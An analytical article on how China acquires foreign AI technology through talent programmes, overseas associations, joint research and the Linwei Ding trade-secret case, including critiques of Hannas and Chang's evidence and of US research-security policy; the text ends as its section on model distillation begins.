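# China's legal and illegal channels for acquiring foreign AI technology

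## Hannas and Tatlow's account: legal, illegal and extralegal transfer

Technology transfer is the movement of technical knowledge, products or skills from one country or organisation to another, by any means. A firm that licenses a patent to a foreign manufacturer transfers technology, and so does an engineer who copies his employer's files before taking a job abroad. The Chinese government has worked to acquire foreign technology almost since the People's Republic was founded in 1949. It relied on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, set up a national system for collecting foreign scientific literature in 1956, expanded study abroad and joint research after 1978, and from 1994 offered scientists overseas incentives to return or to help from abroad. In 2017 it made artificial intelligence (AI) a national priority, and ministries, cities and companies began to look for foreign AI expertise through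 existing channels.

William Hannas and his co-authors hold that China obtains most of its foreign technology by means that are legal, or that nobody outside China monitors, and that espionage accounts for a smaller part. They think the usual Western emphasis on spies and hackers is misplaced. Hannas trained as a linguist in East Asian languages and spent years at the CIA, where he managed the study of openly published Chinese scientific material. He is now lead analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University.

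Hannas's first book on the subject, *Chinese Industrial Espionage* (2013), written with James Mulvenon and Anna Puglisi, already tended toward this approach. Arturo Munoz, reviewing it for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2015, admired the book but thought its title misleading, since a large part of it deals with overt mechanisms. *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang, 2019), written with the CSET analyst Huey-Meei Chang, then applied the approach to AI and was the centre's first report. The broadest statement is *China's Quest for Foreign Technology: Beyond Espionage* (Hannas and Tatlow, 2021), a collection that Hannas edited with Didi Kirsten Tatlow of the German Council on Foreign Relations and that came out in September 2020. Its chapters, by seventeen specialists, cover subjects from trade and talent schemes to Germany, Japan, the Chinese army and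 the surveillance state.

Most of the evidence comes from public Chinese-language material, such as ministry notices, technology park websites and the posted minutes of associations. Readers can therefore check the claims, but a park manager or association secretary who wants favour from a ministry has good reason to inflate the number of projects delivered. Hannas and Chang mark some of the membership figures they repeat as "claimed".

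### The three classes

Hannas and Chang classify the channels by their legal status in the country the technology comes from, regardless of Chinese law.

| Class | Test | Examples from Hannas and Chang's lists |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Breaks no law of the source country | Direct purchases; investment in companies or their acquisition; joint research agreements; enrolment at US universities; conferences; patent mining; Chinese labs in the US |
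| Illegal | Breaks a law or a binding agreement | Hacking; traditional espionage; insider operations; breach of contract or of a non-disclosure agreement; wilful patent infringement; reverse engineering |
| Extralegal | Escapes outside scrutiny, so that its legality is unknowable | Technology transfer centres; parks for returning scholars; recruiting websites; professional and alumni associations; front organisations for Chinese government offices |

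The "illegal" category here includes acts that differ in legal status. Hacking is a crime, while breach of contract is usually a matter for a civil court. Reverse engineering, or taking a product apart to learn how it works, is often lawful, and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 expressly excludes it from the improper means of acquiring a trade secret.

Hannas and Tatlow's distinctive term "extralegal" refers to operations whose legality cannot be determined "because no one is looking", as Hannas (2023) put it in *Testimony before the House Committee on the Judiciary*. For example, a scientist might keep her post at an American university while sending advice to a laboratory in China. Whether she breaks any rule depends on what she sends, what her contract forbids and what her grants require her to disclose. If nobody outside China sees the correspondence, nobody can tell whether she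 has broken a rule, and she may have done nothing wrong.

"Extralegal" therefore describes what an observer knows about a transfer. Better monitoring would empty the class by showing each case to be legal or illegal. The lists also differ in kind, since the legal and illegal ones consist mainly of acts and the extralegal ones consist of organisations and people. "Conferences and colloquia" appear as legal and "technology transfer forums" as extralegal, though a single event could easily be both. These problems would make it hard to count transfers by class, which may be one reason Hannas and Chang never do.

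Hannas and Tatlow give "extralegal" as one of several names for China's less typical methods, along with "informal" and the more recent "non-traditional collection". A non-traditional collector is someone who passes on technology but is not a professional spy, such as a student, scholar or businessperson. The terms overlap but don't mean the same thing. A visiting student who copies files in breach of a confidentiality agreement is a non-traditional collector, but the copying is illegal rather than extralegal. Conversely, Hannas and Chang's list of extralegal personnel includes science officers at Chinese consulates and the staff of the state's literature-collection network, who do this work for a living. In 2023, Hannas put the size of that network at more than 100,000 professionals.

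Sources disagree about how much China relies on amateur collectors. The 2013 book attacked the "thousand grains of sand" theory, which holds that Chinese intelligence depends on large numbers of them, and found that Chinese case officers work much as other countries' do. Munoz thought the book overcorrected. He pointed to senior FBI counterintelligence officers, cited in an earlier book by David Wise, who said China co-opts some of the students, business travellers and scientists who visit the United States each year.

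### From a directive to an overseas association

Hannas and Chang describe how a priority set in Beijing reaches Chinese engineers abroad. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues a directive. Ministries turn it into their own plans, and outreach offices broadcast calls for people with the right skills. International conferences on the theme follow, and the theme eventually appears in the minutes that overseas associations post online. The documents typically cite the original directive, so an outsider can trace them back to it.

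In July 2017 the State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council called for "specialized channels" and special policies to bring in leading scientists from abroad in machine learning, autonomous driving and robotics. It also encouraged "flexible introduction", by which an expert contributes through joint projects or technical advice, and pointed officials to the Thousand Talents Plan, the state's best-known recruitment scheme. It promised to help Chinese AI companies buy or invest in foreign firms or open research centres abroad, and it encouraged foreign companies to open research centres in China.

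The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology followed in December 2017 with a three-year action plan. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), the ministry wanted to attract and train AI talent "in a variety of ways" and to make full use of bilateral and multilateral cooperation. Hannas and Chang translate the Chinese phrase as "by various means" and call it a canonical expression for informal access. Without that reading, the sentence is one that any industry ministry might write. Hannas has read far more of this literature than most people and may well be right about the idiom, but the phrase is too ordinary to be strong evidence on its own. The Education Ministry's plan of April 2018 is more explicit. It includes setting up joint laboratories, recruiting foreign scholars to help build new disciplines, and promoting Chinese scholars to important posts in international academic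 bodies.

In its 2018 call for returning scholars to apply for start-up support, the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security put AI eighth among the fields it wanted. It moved AI up to second for 2019. The organisers of a yearly convention in Guangzhou, where overseas experts meet Chinese companies, sought AI skills each year from 2017 to 2019. The North American Chinese Scholars International Exchange Center, an association in McLean, Virginia, passed two AI-related projects to the city of Tangshan in 2010 and proposed eight in 2019.

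The dates and wording of these documents match, but only a theme is passed down the chain. None of the documents contains an order to obtain a particular algorithm from a particular laboratory. Hannas and Chang concede that collection tailored to a state-favoured project cannot normally be traced in open sources to an originating office. They also call much of the network "disorganized and duplicative" and attribute it mostly to ad hoc initiatives, with ministries adding new incentive schemes to old ones. They consider only some parts highly systematic, including the work of exploiting patents and standards, procuring open literature and spotting talent.

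This caveat is hard to reconcile with their summary, in which the state, Chinese organisations and the diaspora respond "in lockstep" to the challenge of AI. The caveat fits the evidence better, since applicants will relabel and redirect their projects once a funding call names AI, without needing to coordinate. Most of the 2017 plan concerns domestic research, university departments, industrial uses and regulation, and in it the State Council admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It is unsurprising that a government in that position would try to hire abroad, and Hannas and Chang advise the United States to do the same.

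### The 2019 survey of AI channels

Hannas and Chang searched recent online postings and concluded that China was using most of its established transfer channels to acquire foreign AI technology. They listed sixteen kinds of channel, of which the commercial ones are the most concrete.

Foreign companies had opened AI laboratories in China. Microsoft had run a research centre in Beijing since 1998, Google had opened an AI centre there in late 2017, IBM had research facilities in Beijing and Shanghai, and Amazon announced an AI institute in Shanghai in 2018. The companies gain local talent and products that suit Chinese customers. Hannas and Chang write that, in exchange for access to its market, China expects them to share the technology they develop in the country and some of what they bring with them. All of this can be legal. Four years later, Hannas told Congress that the scale of the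 legal support American multinationals gave Chinese AI shocked even him.

Chinese companies also had laboratories in the United States. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had laboratories in Sunnyvale, California. Alibaba had outposts in Sunnyvale and near Seattle, where Tencent had opened an AI laboratory in 2017. Hundreds of smaller Chinese or Chinese-funded AI companies had an American presence. These laboratories let companies hire people who would not move to China, and keep up with a research community by taking part in it.

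Returnee parks are subsidised complexes in China for start-ups built on technology that their founders acquired abroad. Hannas and Chang found AI, machine-learning or smart-manufacturing start-ups in such parks in 22 places, from Beijing to Hohhot. Applicants usually need a foreign master's degree or higher and "independent intellectual property rights" to the technology they bring. Hannas and Chang could not establish how strictly officials enforce the second condition, which matters because ownership depends on how the founder developed the technology. A founder who developed a method in her own time may own it, but if she developed it as a doctoral student or an employee, the university or company may have a claim to it and may never learn that the start-up exists.

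Citing the market-research firm CB Insights, Hannas and Chang count 641 AI investments in the United States by China-based investors between 2012 and mid-2017, worth $19 billion in total. They say the deals also covered robotics and augmented or virtual reality, and the CB Insights title presents AI as one of several "hot areas" of Chinese investment, so 641 is better read as an upper limit on the number of AI deals. A stake in a company also does not by itself deliver technology, because a minority shareholder may see only the quarterly accounts, whereas an acquirer gets the engineers and the code.

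Hannas and Chang chose examples they considered representative and did not try to be exhaustive. They know of no metric for comparing how much the two countries benefit from joint laboratories, and they say much the same of Chinese state investment in American start-ups and of Chinese students at American universities. They write in an endnote that documented cases of espionage, "if they exist at all", are beyond the scope of an unclassified study.

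That endnote matters because the report's best-known finding is that the main practices behind AI transfers are not illegal. A study that leaves out the illegal cases cannot establish this by comparison, and the report presents it as something its authors "judge". The judgement is informed, and it seems plausible for the years before 2019, when the leading laboratories published most of what they found and Chinese researchers could read it. But it is not a measurement, and applying it to a period in which the leading companies keep their best methods secret would require fresh evidence.

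### The hybrid innovation claim

Hannas and Chang's opening chapter, *Chinese Technology Transfer*, describes a "composite" or hybrid system in which China exploits foreign successes and draws on its own resources as needed. They trace the idea to the nineteenth-century formula of Chinese learning for substance and Western learning for application, by which officials hoped to import technology without importing the society that had produced it. In their conclusion to the book, Hannas and Tatlow call the mixture of borrowing, theft and domestic development "remarkably effective". They say it lets China stay at or near parity with advanced countries while its rulers avoid the openness on which democracies rely.

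Reviewers mostly accepted this. Joseph Vann, in *China's Insatiable Thirst For Tech*, called the book superb and wondered whether the West should build a composite system of its own. Andrew Nathan, in *Foreign Affairs*, found it "deeply researched and sophisticated". The most critical extract on the publisher's page is from *CHOICE*, which reviews books for academic libraries. In it, D. Mitch recommended the volume but said that its chapters read like intelligence briefs and were often light on analysis. That criticism is fair, particularly of the hybrid claim. In the 2019 report, the best evidence Hannas and Chang offer that transfer works is the parity China has reached in many fields, the spread of transfer programmes and the money China spends on them. The programmes and the spending show that officials believe transfer works. Parity would be evidence that it does if one could separate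 the part due to transfer from the part due to Chinese research, but Hannas and Chang do not try to do this.

Their cultural explanation is even weaker. Hannas and Chang say China excels at creativity that rearranges a given context, while they associate creativity that joins ideas from distant fields with fundamental breakthroughs and the West. The scholarship they cite for a Chinese bias against radical innovation dates from 1964 to 2003. They call the West's creative advantage poorly supported by evidence, yet write of China's "creativity problem". They also remark, correctly, that the diaspora and the internationalisation of science have made talk of what "China" can and cannot do mostly meaningless, which undercuts their own theory. A simpler explanation is that any country behind the technological frontier will find it cheaper to borrow than to invent.

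Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology, dispute that borrowing is cheaper. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argue that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. Imperial Germany could build a battleship to rival Britain's *Dreadnought*, whereas China has struggled to match American stealth fighters despite foreign investment, trade and cyberespionage on a huge scale. They explained why in an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*. Much of the knowledge is tacit, held in the experience of thousands of people rather than in blueprints. Stolen designs may be incomplete or out of date, and an impurity in a turbine blade can destroy an engine. By then, China had spent more than $20 billion in a decade on aircraft engines that still exploded in ground tests. The brothers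 said imitation was far harder than it used to be, but not impossible. Most objections came from political scientists, and *International Security* published an exchange on the subject by Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019), *Correspondence*.

The Gillis' argument is about weapons and applies only partly to AI. Code can be copied perfectly, researchers have published many of the central methods, and a failed training run wastes money but doesn't destroy an aircraft, as a failed engine can. Chip manufacture looks much more like weapons production. The Gillis' point about tacit knowledge does apply to AI, since a team that has trained very large models knows things it has never written down. But this mainly limits what theft can achieve. If blueprints are not enough, then people, shared laboratories and long collaboration matter more. Those are the channels Hannas and his co-authors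 want watched, so the two sides are closer on this point than they look.

Another objection concerns application, which Hannas and Chang regard as a Chinese strength and think may matter more than invention. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that China is much better at innovating than at spreading technology through its economy, and that its businesses have been slow to adopt industrial robots, smart sensors and key industrial software. The two claims can both be true, because a few companies may turn an idea into a product very fast while most factories do not adopt it. But Ding's finding limits how much the hybrid system can be said to have done for China as a whole.

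For AI models themselves, the forecast of near-parity has held up well. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Within a day, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), it had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for frontend coding, the first Chinese model to do so. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded too much from this one leaderboard, and American companies have released stronger models since. DW (2026) was more accurate in putting the Chinese lag at a few months.

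In 2023 Hannas warned Congress against treating China's lag in language models as permanent. He was right about that, but less right about how China would narrow the gap. In the same testimony he described brain-inspired AI as the Chinese effort that outsiders were overlooking, yet the models that closed most of the gap are large language models of the kind American companies build. This is consistent with borrowing, but equally consistent with capable Chinese engineers reading the published research and doing the rest themselves, and a model's benchmark ranking can't be used to tell which happened. Chinese officials now have concerns about technology transfer too. The Wire China notes that shortly before Kimi K3 appeared, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models.

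## People and joint research: talent programmes, overseas associations and research security

China seeks the unwritten knowledge of foreign AI laboratories by hiring the people who have it and by working with them. Its state talent programmes pay experts abroad to move to China or to contribute from where they are. Hannas and Chang put the number of programmes in the hundreds, including those that provinces and cities run.

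### How a talent programme works

A talent programme begins when a ministry or local government issues a call listing the fields it wants. Recruiting websites, consulates and associations of Chinese professionals abroad then circulate it. In April 2019, for example, a network for Chinese American professors carried a notice for Pinghu, a city in Zhejiang province, that included projects in AI and robotics.

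Officials also look for candidates themselves. Hannas and Chang mention talent spotters attached to factories and laboratories, and an exchange association under state guidance that sent scouts to an AI trade fair in Japan in 2018. According to Daniels (2023), in *CSET Analyses of China's Technology Policies and Ecosystem*, more than 140 science officers at embassies and consulates contribute to a monthly bulletin of foreign technologies and possible partners. The issues from 2015 to 2020 listed 642 projects in 37 countries, nearly half of them in biotechnology or AI. A listing shows that a diplomat thought a project promising, but does not show whether anyone in China obtained the technology.

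*The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition* (Brazil, 2025) reports that the Communist Party's Organisation Department, which controls senior appointments, approves everyone the Thousand Talents Plan recruits. Recruits receive some mix of salary, subsidies and research money. Americans are most familiar with the contract of Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department. US prosecutors said that Wuhan University of Technology offered him up to $50,000 a month, about $158,000 in living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory.

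A recruit's obligations depend on the kind of appointment. Some recruits move to China, where they run a laboratory, teach or start a company. Their old employer knows that they have left, and the legal question is whether they took anything that belonged to it. Under the "two bases" arrangement, the expert stays in a job abroad and sends information to China. Brazil, drawing on Jeffrey Stoff's chapter in Hannas and Tatlow's book, writes that such recruits must sometimes hide the nature of their Chinese work from unauthorised parties, including the foreign employer. This secrecy clause is the main reason the arrangement is suspect. The employer may own the results, or may be paying for hours that the Chinese side also pays for, and the recruit is bound not to tell it.

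These contracts can also harm the recruits. Brazil describes the case of the German scientist Ulf Leonhardt, whose Chinese hosts did not tell him that his research was helping a military project and did not pay him all they had promised.

Evidence of what recruits and other contacts deliver comes mostly from the recruiters. The exchange association that sent scouts to Japan listed about 6,570 "foreign intellectual transfers" on its website. Hannas and Chang identify three that involve AI: an interface technology from Iowa State University, a health monitor from the Australian National University and a camera researched at the University of Alabama. They do not establish whether the universities had licensed any of these technologies, which would make those transfers ordinary sales.

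### Thousand Talents and its successors

The Thousand Talents Plan began in 2008 and built on older schemes such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences' 100 Plan of 1994. A party coordination group ran it on behalf of about twenty ministry-level bodies. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2019 that the plan had recruited more than 7,000 people by 2017. China had reason to want AI specialists in particular. *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (Allen, 2019) cites a Tsinghua University study that counted 18,232 AI professionals in China at the end of 2017, second only to the United States, but just 977 in the top tier, compared with 5,518 Americans.

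The plan's website used to publish the names of those selected but had stopped by September 2019. Hannas and Chang give no reason. *Nature* had reported in October 2018 that names were disappearing amid growing American scrutiny, and that institutions had been told, in a notice attributed to China's main science funder, to leave the programme's name out of interview invitations. The obvious explanation is that the secrecy was meant to protect recruits from investigation. It also made them look guiltier, and made it harder to show that most had done nothing wrong.

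Recruitment continued under other names. Reuters reported in August 2023 that Qiming, a programme overseen by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, had taken over much of the work, focusing on sensitive fields such as semiconductors and offering signing bonuses of three to five million yuan. The science funder now runs a grant for outstanding young researchers from overseas that serves much the same purpose as the old youth branch.

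With the lists gone, Hannas and Chang searched online for the programme's name together with AI disciplines and stopped at 100 examples. These people were overwhelmingly from the United States. Most were university professors, some of them heads of department, with specialities such as deep learning and intelligent robotics. Some held posts in both China and the United States, and some had received money from both governments, including from the US Department of Defense.

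The sample proves that the programme recruited AI researchers in America, but little else. A keyword search finds people who list the award on a public page, as professors do. It misses most engineers in companies, as well as the people investigators worry about, who conceal the connection. Because the search stopped at 100, it also doesn't show the total, or what share of all recruits worked on AI.

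### Overseas professional associations

Hannas and Chang count about two dozen major Chinese-American science and engineering associations, and about as many in Europe. Most members are engineers and academics of Chinese origin who join for ordinary professional reasons. The associations matter for technology transfer because Chinese consulates court them and Chinese cities invite their members to present projects. In 2017, ten members of a federation based in Atlanta pitched ten AI and robotics projects at a promotion meeting in Huishan, in Jiangsu province. In October 2018, a Midwestern association whose members had once included serving Chinese officials set up a branch for big data and AI. New groups devoted to AI appeared in Japan, Britain and Germany at about the same time.

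These bodies vary in how closely they serve the Chinese state. Hannas and Chang describe some as loose guilds, and think others might have to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, the US law that requires people acting for a foreign government or other foreign principal to declare it. This difference is important, and membership figures don't capture it. One association in Santa Clara claims to have 21,000 members and to have supported 5,000 start-ups, but attending its annual AI conference does not in itself transfer technology. It would be more useful to know what happened to projects after they were pitched, such as which city funded them and who owned the underlying work, but Hannas and Chang rarely have this evidence.

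### Joint papers and the 53% figure

Co-authorship is the most open of these channels. Two groups that write a paper together exchange drafts, code and advice for months before publishing the result for everyone to read, and each learns how the other works. The practice has official roots in a science agreement that the United States and China signed in 1979. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* says that American policymakers long regarded such collaboration as a source of their own country's renewal. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2023) finds that both countries benefit.

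*International Collaboration in Selected Critical and Emerging Fields*, a 2024 brief by Boothby and Schneider for the US National Science Foundation's statistics centre, found that 17% of China's AI papers from 2017 to 2022 were international, compared with 37% of American and 61% of British ones. It counted a paper as international if it had authors at institutions in more than one country. The Chinese share peaked at 23% in 2015. Hannas and Chang, citing the Tsinghua study, say that foreign collaborators helped write 53% of China's AI papers. They seem to have reported the study faithfully, since Allen quotes it as saying that "more than half" were international joint publications, but the figure is hard to believe given the brief's much lower count.

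Differences in how the two studies define AI could explain a gap of a few points but hardly thirty. The Tsinghua team may have counted only a select group of papers, such as the most cited, where joint work is usually more common. The lower figure also fits a report by the publisher Elsevier that found relatively little cooperation between Chinese researchers and leading foreign companies and institutes, according to Caixin Global's *China is Top Producer of AI Papers, But Researchers Are 'Isolated'* (2019). However, this support is weaker than it looks because Boothby and Schneider took their data from Elsevier's database.

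The correction changes Hannas and Chang's argument. They reasoned that, since China publishes more AI papers than any other country, the rest of the world might gain more than China does from the spread of knowledge, and they offered the 53% figure as a reason for caution. The corrected figure of 17% removes most of that reason. About five in six Chinese AI papers came from authors in China alone, and foreigners could read them for the price of a subscription. Their quality was lower on average, however. Elsevier found that Chinese AI papers drew slightly fewer citations than the world average in 2017, while American ones drew about 50% more. China also publishes so many AI papers that even a small share involves a lot of contact with foreign researchers. On Boothby and Schneider's figures, China took part in roughly 6,800 international AI papers in 2022, and the United States in about 4,900.

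### What happened to the recruits

The best study of a talent programme's results appeared in *Science* in January 2023. In it, Dongbo Shi, Yanbo Wang and a colleague examined the Young Thousand Talents programme, the branch for early-career scientists. They followed 339 scientists from the first four cohorts before and after their return to China, according to Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*. They compared them with scientists who had stayed abroad but had earned doctorates at the same institution, in the same field and at about the same time, and had similar early publication records, according to HKU Business School (2023), where Wang teaches.

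More than half of the recruits came from the world's top hundred doctoral programmes, and as a group they ranked around the top 15% of young researchers in the United States. Those in the top 10% were less likely to go, even when they had an offer. After returning, the recruits were 27% more productive than their peers overseas. The gain came mainly from papers on which they were the last-named author, who in many sciences is the head of the laboratory. The study attributes the gain to bigger budgets and teams, especially in biology and chemistry.

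Most recruits had been postdocs or research fellows, so the programme largely turned junior researchers into heads of their own groups. That is a real achievement, and it embarrasses American science funding, which had left them waiting. But it is different from acquiring foreign technology. Papers are public, and the study didn't measure whether anyone brought home unpublished methods. The matching also couldn't capture every difference between scientists. Someone who gives up a life abroad to run a laboratory may be more ambitious than a scientist with a similar record who stays.

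*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) provides more direct, though rougher, evidence on AI. It traces the careers of the people who wrote the Chinese company DeepSeek's first five papers, using institutional affiliations from OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. Of the 201 authors with known affiliations, out of 223 in total, 111 had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had at some point had an American affiliation, 31 of them for a single year. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution (2026) extended the count to seven papers and 356 authors, with similar results. It could establish affiliations for 271 of them, of whom 145 (53.5%) had purely Chinese careers. Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

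Some of the American connections are doubtful. Catalogues like OpenAlex assemble author profiles automatically and can merge people who share a name. Zegart and Johnston credit a Minghua Zhang with more than a decade at Stony Brook University, where an atmospheric scientist of that name is a professor. They also list a Wenfeng Liang who moved back and forth across the Pacific, but DeepSeek's founder, who has that name, studied and made his career in China. Such errors would add foreign ties and citations that the real authors lack. The home-grown share is therefore probably a minimum, and the finding that the US-linked authors are the most accomplished needs checking by hand.

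Zegart and Johnston call this movement of researchers a "one-way knowledge transfer" to China. Their data show where people went, but not what they took with them or whether a talent programme played any part in the move. Many may simply have gone home to a good job. The result fits poorly with Hannas and Chang's account in one respect, because more than half the researchers behind some of China's best-known AI work had no recorded training abroad. The senior staff fit the account better, since only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had purely Chinese careers.

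### The dispute over "non-traditional collectors"

In February 2018 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that almost every FBI field office was seeing non-traditional collectors, especially in universities, and that academics were naive about them. He described China as a threat from its whole society as well as its government. The argument for the term "non-traditional collectors" is that a counterintelligence service that looks only for trained spies will miss a state that gathers technology through students and professors. Talent contracts with secrecy clauses support this argument, and officials say that China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires citizens and organisations to assist intelligence work, does too.

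Critics reply that the category has no clear limits. It covers people who are not professional spies, so the only remaining ground for suspicion is a connection with China, which Chinese scientists have from birth. The intelligence law makes this worse, because it applies to every Chinese citizen and so gives no reason to suspect one more than another. Hannas and Chang very roughly estimated that 2,600 to 3,500 Chinese nationals were doing graduate or postdoctoral work on AI in the United States. If even a few dozen were passing on things they shouldn't, a policy of suspecting the whole group would be wrong about nearly all of them.

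The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft, and soon began charging academics with failing to disclose Chinese posts and grants. By December 2021, *MIT Technology Review* had counted 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, about a quarter of whom had been convicted. Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act.

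The heritage figure alone does not prove bias, since the programmes mainly recruit from the diaspora. The weakness of the academic cases is better evidence of bias. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT after learning that the Energy Department had not required him to disclose what they accused him of hiding. Their best-known success was convicting Lieber, who is not of Chinese origin. Brazil presents him as a man paid to bring federally funded research to China, but the jury convicted him of lying to investigators and of tax offences, and prosecutors never charged him with passing on secrets. He took a post in Shenzhen in 2025.

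The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led the department's national security division, said he had found no sign of prejudice in the decisions to prosecute, but conceded that grouping the cases under China's name had created a harmful perception of prejudice.

By then the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had been making its own inquiries for years, mostly out of public view. *Science* reported in March 2023 that the NIH had raised concerns about 246 scientists, of whom 103 lost their jobs. Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues measured the wider effect in *PNAS* in 2024, using the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. After the inquiries began, scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues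 in other foreign countries, and the gap was wider when the team accounted for the papers' impact. The comparison is sensible, though the trade war and the pandemic also disrupted work with China in particular.

Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). They found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought of leaving the United States. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true shares may be lower. According to figures released by the Asian American Scholar Forum, more than 1,400 scientists of Chinese descent switched from an American affiliation to a Chinese one in 2021, about a fifth more than the year before. A policy meant to stop knowledge going to China may well have pushed some of these scientists to take theirs there.

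### Research security rules and the 2019 recommendations

Research security means the rules and practices meant to stop research from being misused or improperly passed to foreign states. US rules now rely mainly on disclosure. Since 2021, federal law has required researchers applying for government funding to declare all their other current and pending support, foreign or domestic. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 also bars anyone in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" from working on a federally funded project.

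A programme is malign if it meets two conditions. First, its sponsor must be China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or an institution that the US government has listed. Second, it must offer pay or other benefits in return for any of a list of objectionable acts, such as transferring intellectual property without permission, recruiting others, or concealing membership. A two-bases contract with a secrecy clause fits this definition, but a lecture in Beijing or an ordinary joint paper does not.

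Agencies have since tightened their requirements. Since May 2024 the National Science Foundation has required senior researchers to certify each year that they do not belong to any such programme. Since October 2025 it has also required them to take research security training before they apply. NIH adopted the government's common disclosure forms in January 2026. In December 2025 Congress left the SAFE Research Act, a House proposal, out of its annual defence bill. The act would have denied federal funds to scientists who had recently taken part in many kinds of collaboration with China.

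These rules repair the worst fault of the China Initiative, which prosecuted people for breaking disclosure requirements that even the agencies found unclear. They also move some transfers out of Hannas and Chang's extralegal class, because a grant-holder who hides a Chinese contract is now plainly breaking the law. But the rules apply only to people who receive federal money, which leaves out engineers at private AI companies. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing AI secrets, had applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, but university disclosure rules did not cover him. Engineers at such companies are constrained instead by employment contracts, trade secret law and the export controls that cover sharing certain knowledge with foreign nationals.

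In 2019 Hannas and Chang recommended a broader and less punitive approach than the one the United States later adopted. They wanted a task force under the Director of National Intelligence to collect data on transfers, as well as agreed standards for judging which transfers served American and global interests. The government has built nothing on that scale; the closest equivalent is a centre that the National Science Foundation began funding in 2024 to help universities share information about risks. Hannas and Chang preferred standards to lists of sanctioned technologies, but the present rules rely on lists of institutions and programmes. The compulsory training continues their third proposal, a campaign to explain the risks to universities, companies and foreign students.

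The other two proposals were to enlarge America's own scientific workforce and to make it easier for foreign AI specialists to stay. Hannas and Chang suggested a clear path from student visa to citizenship, new visas for AI entrepreneurs and an end to the per-country caps that keep Chinese and Indian applicants waiting for years. Daniels was still recommending looser caps in 2023. The Trump administration instead made it harder to hire foreign specialists in September 2025, when it put a $100,000 charge on many new petitions for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. This is a strange policy for a government worried about talent programmes, because the Young Thousand Talents study suggests that China recruited most easily among young scientists with poor prospects where they were. Offering such scientists green cards and laboratories would have been a cheaper response than investigating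 them.

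## Stolen secrets and copied models: the Ding case and distillation

Hannas and Chang left espionage out of their 2019 survey. A federal court in San Francisco tried an alleged case in January 2026, and the evidence shows how one engineer took AI secrets from Google and what he hoped to do with them in China. Chinese companies can also learn from American AI without an insider, by questioning American models and training their own on the answers.

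### Ding's files and his two companies

Linwei Ding moved from China to California at 23, took a master's degree and worked for two chip-design firms before Google hired him in 2019. He helped develop software for the data centres where Google trains its AI models. He worked partly on clustering, which joins thousands of chips so they can share a single training run. The Wire China reports that he began talking to a recruiter in China in August 2020.

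In spring 2022 the recruiter introduced Ding to Yuan Ye, chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing data-security start-up. They spoke in May. That month Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal pages into the notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded 129 of them to a personal cloud account. In June, Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month, and he accepted.

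In August, Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's software staff about Google's internal document library. Ding replied that confidentiality rules covered the documents, but not what a person knew after leaving the job. He was partly right, because American law lets engineers take their general skills to a new employer, but it also protects trade secrets they have memorized. In any case, he had already uploaded nearly 600 of the documents.

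Ding stopped copying files in spring 2023, after taking 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said that 2,425 of those pages held trade secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, they described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The files covered the hardware and software for training large models, and Ding's customers would still have had to train their own models.

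Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and incorporated his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, in October. MiraclePlus, a Beijing firm that invests in start-ups and coaches their founders, took a 7% stake. At MiraclePlus's investor day in November, while still employed by Google, Ding promised on a slide to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. His list of prospective customers included a state-owned supercomputing company and a research institute of China Mobile. He also applied to a talent programme in Shanghai.

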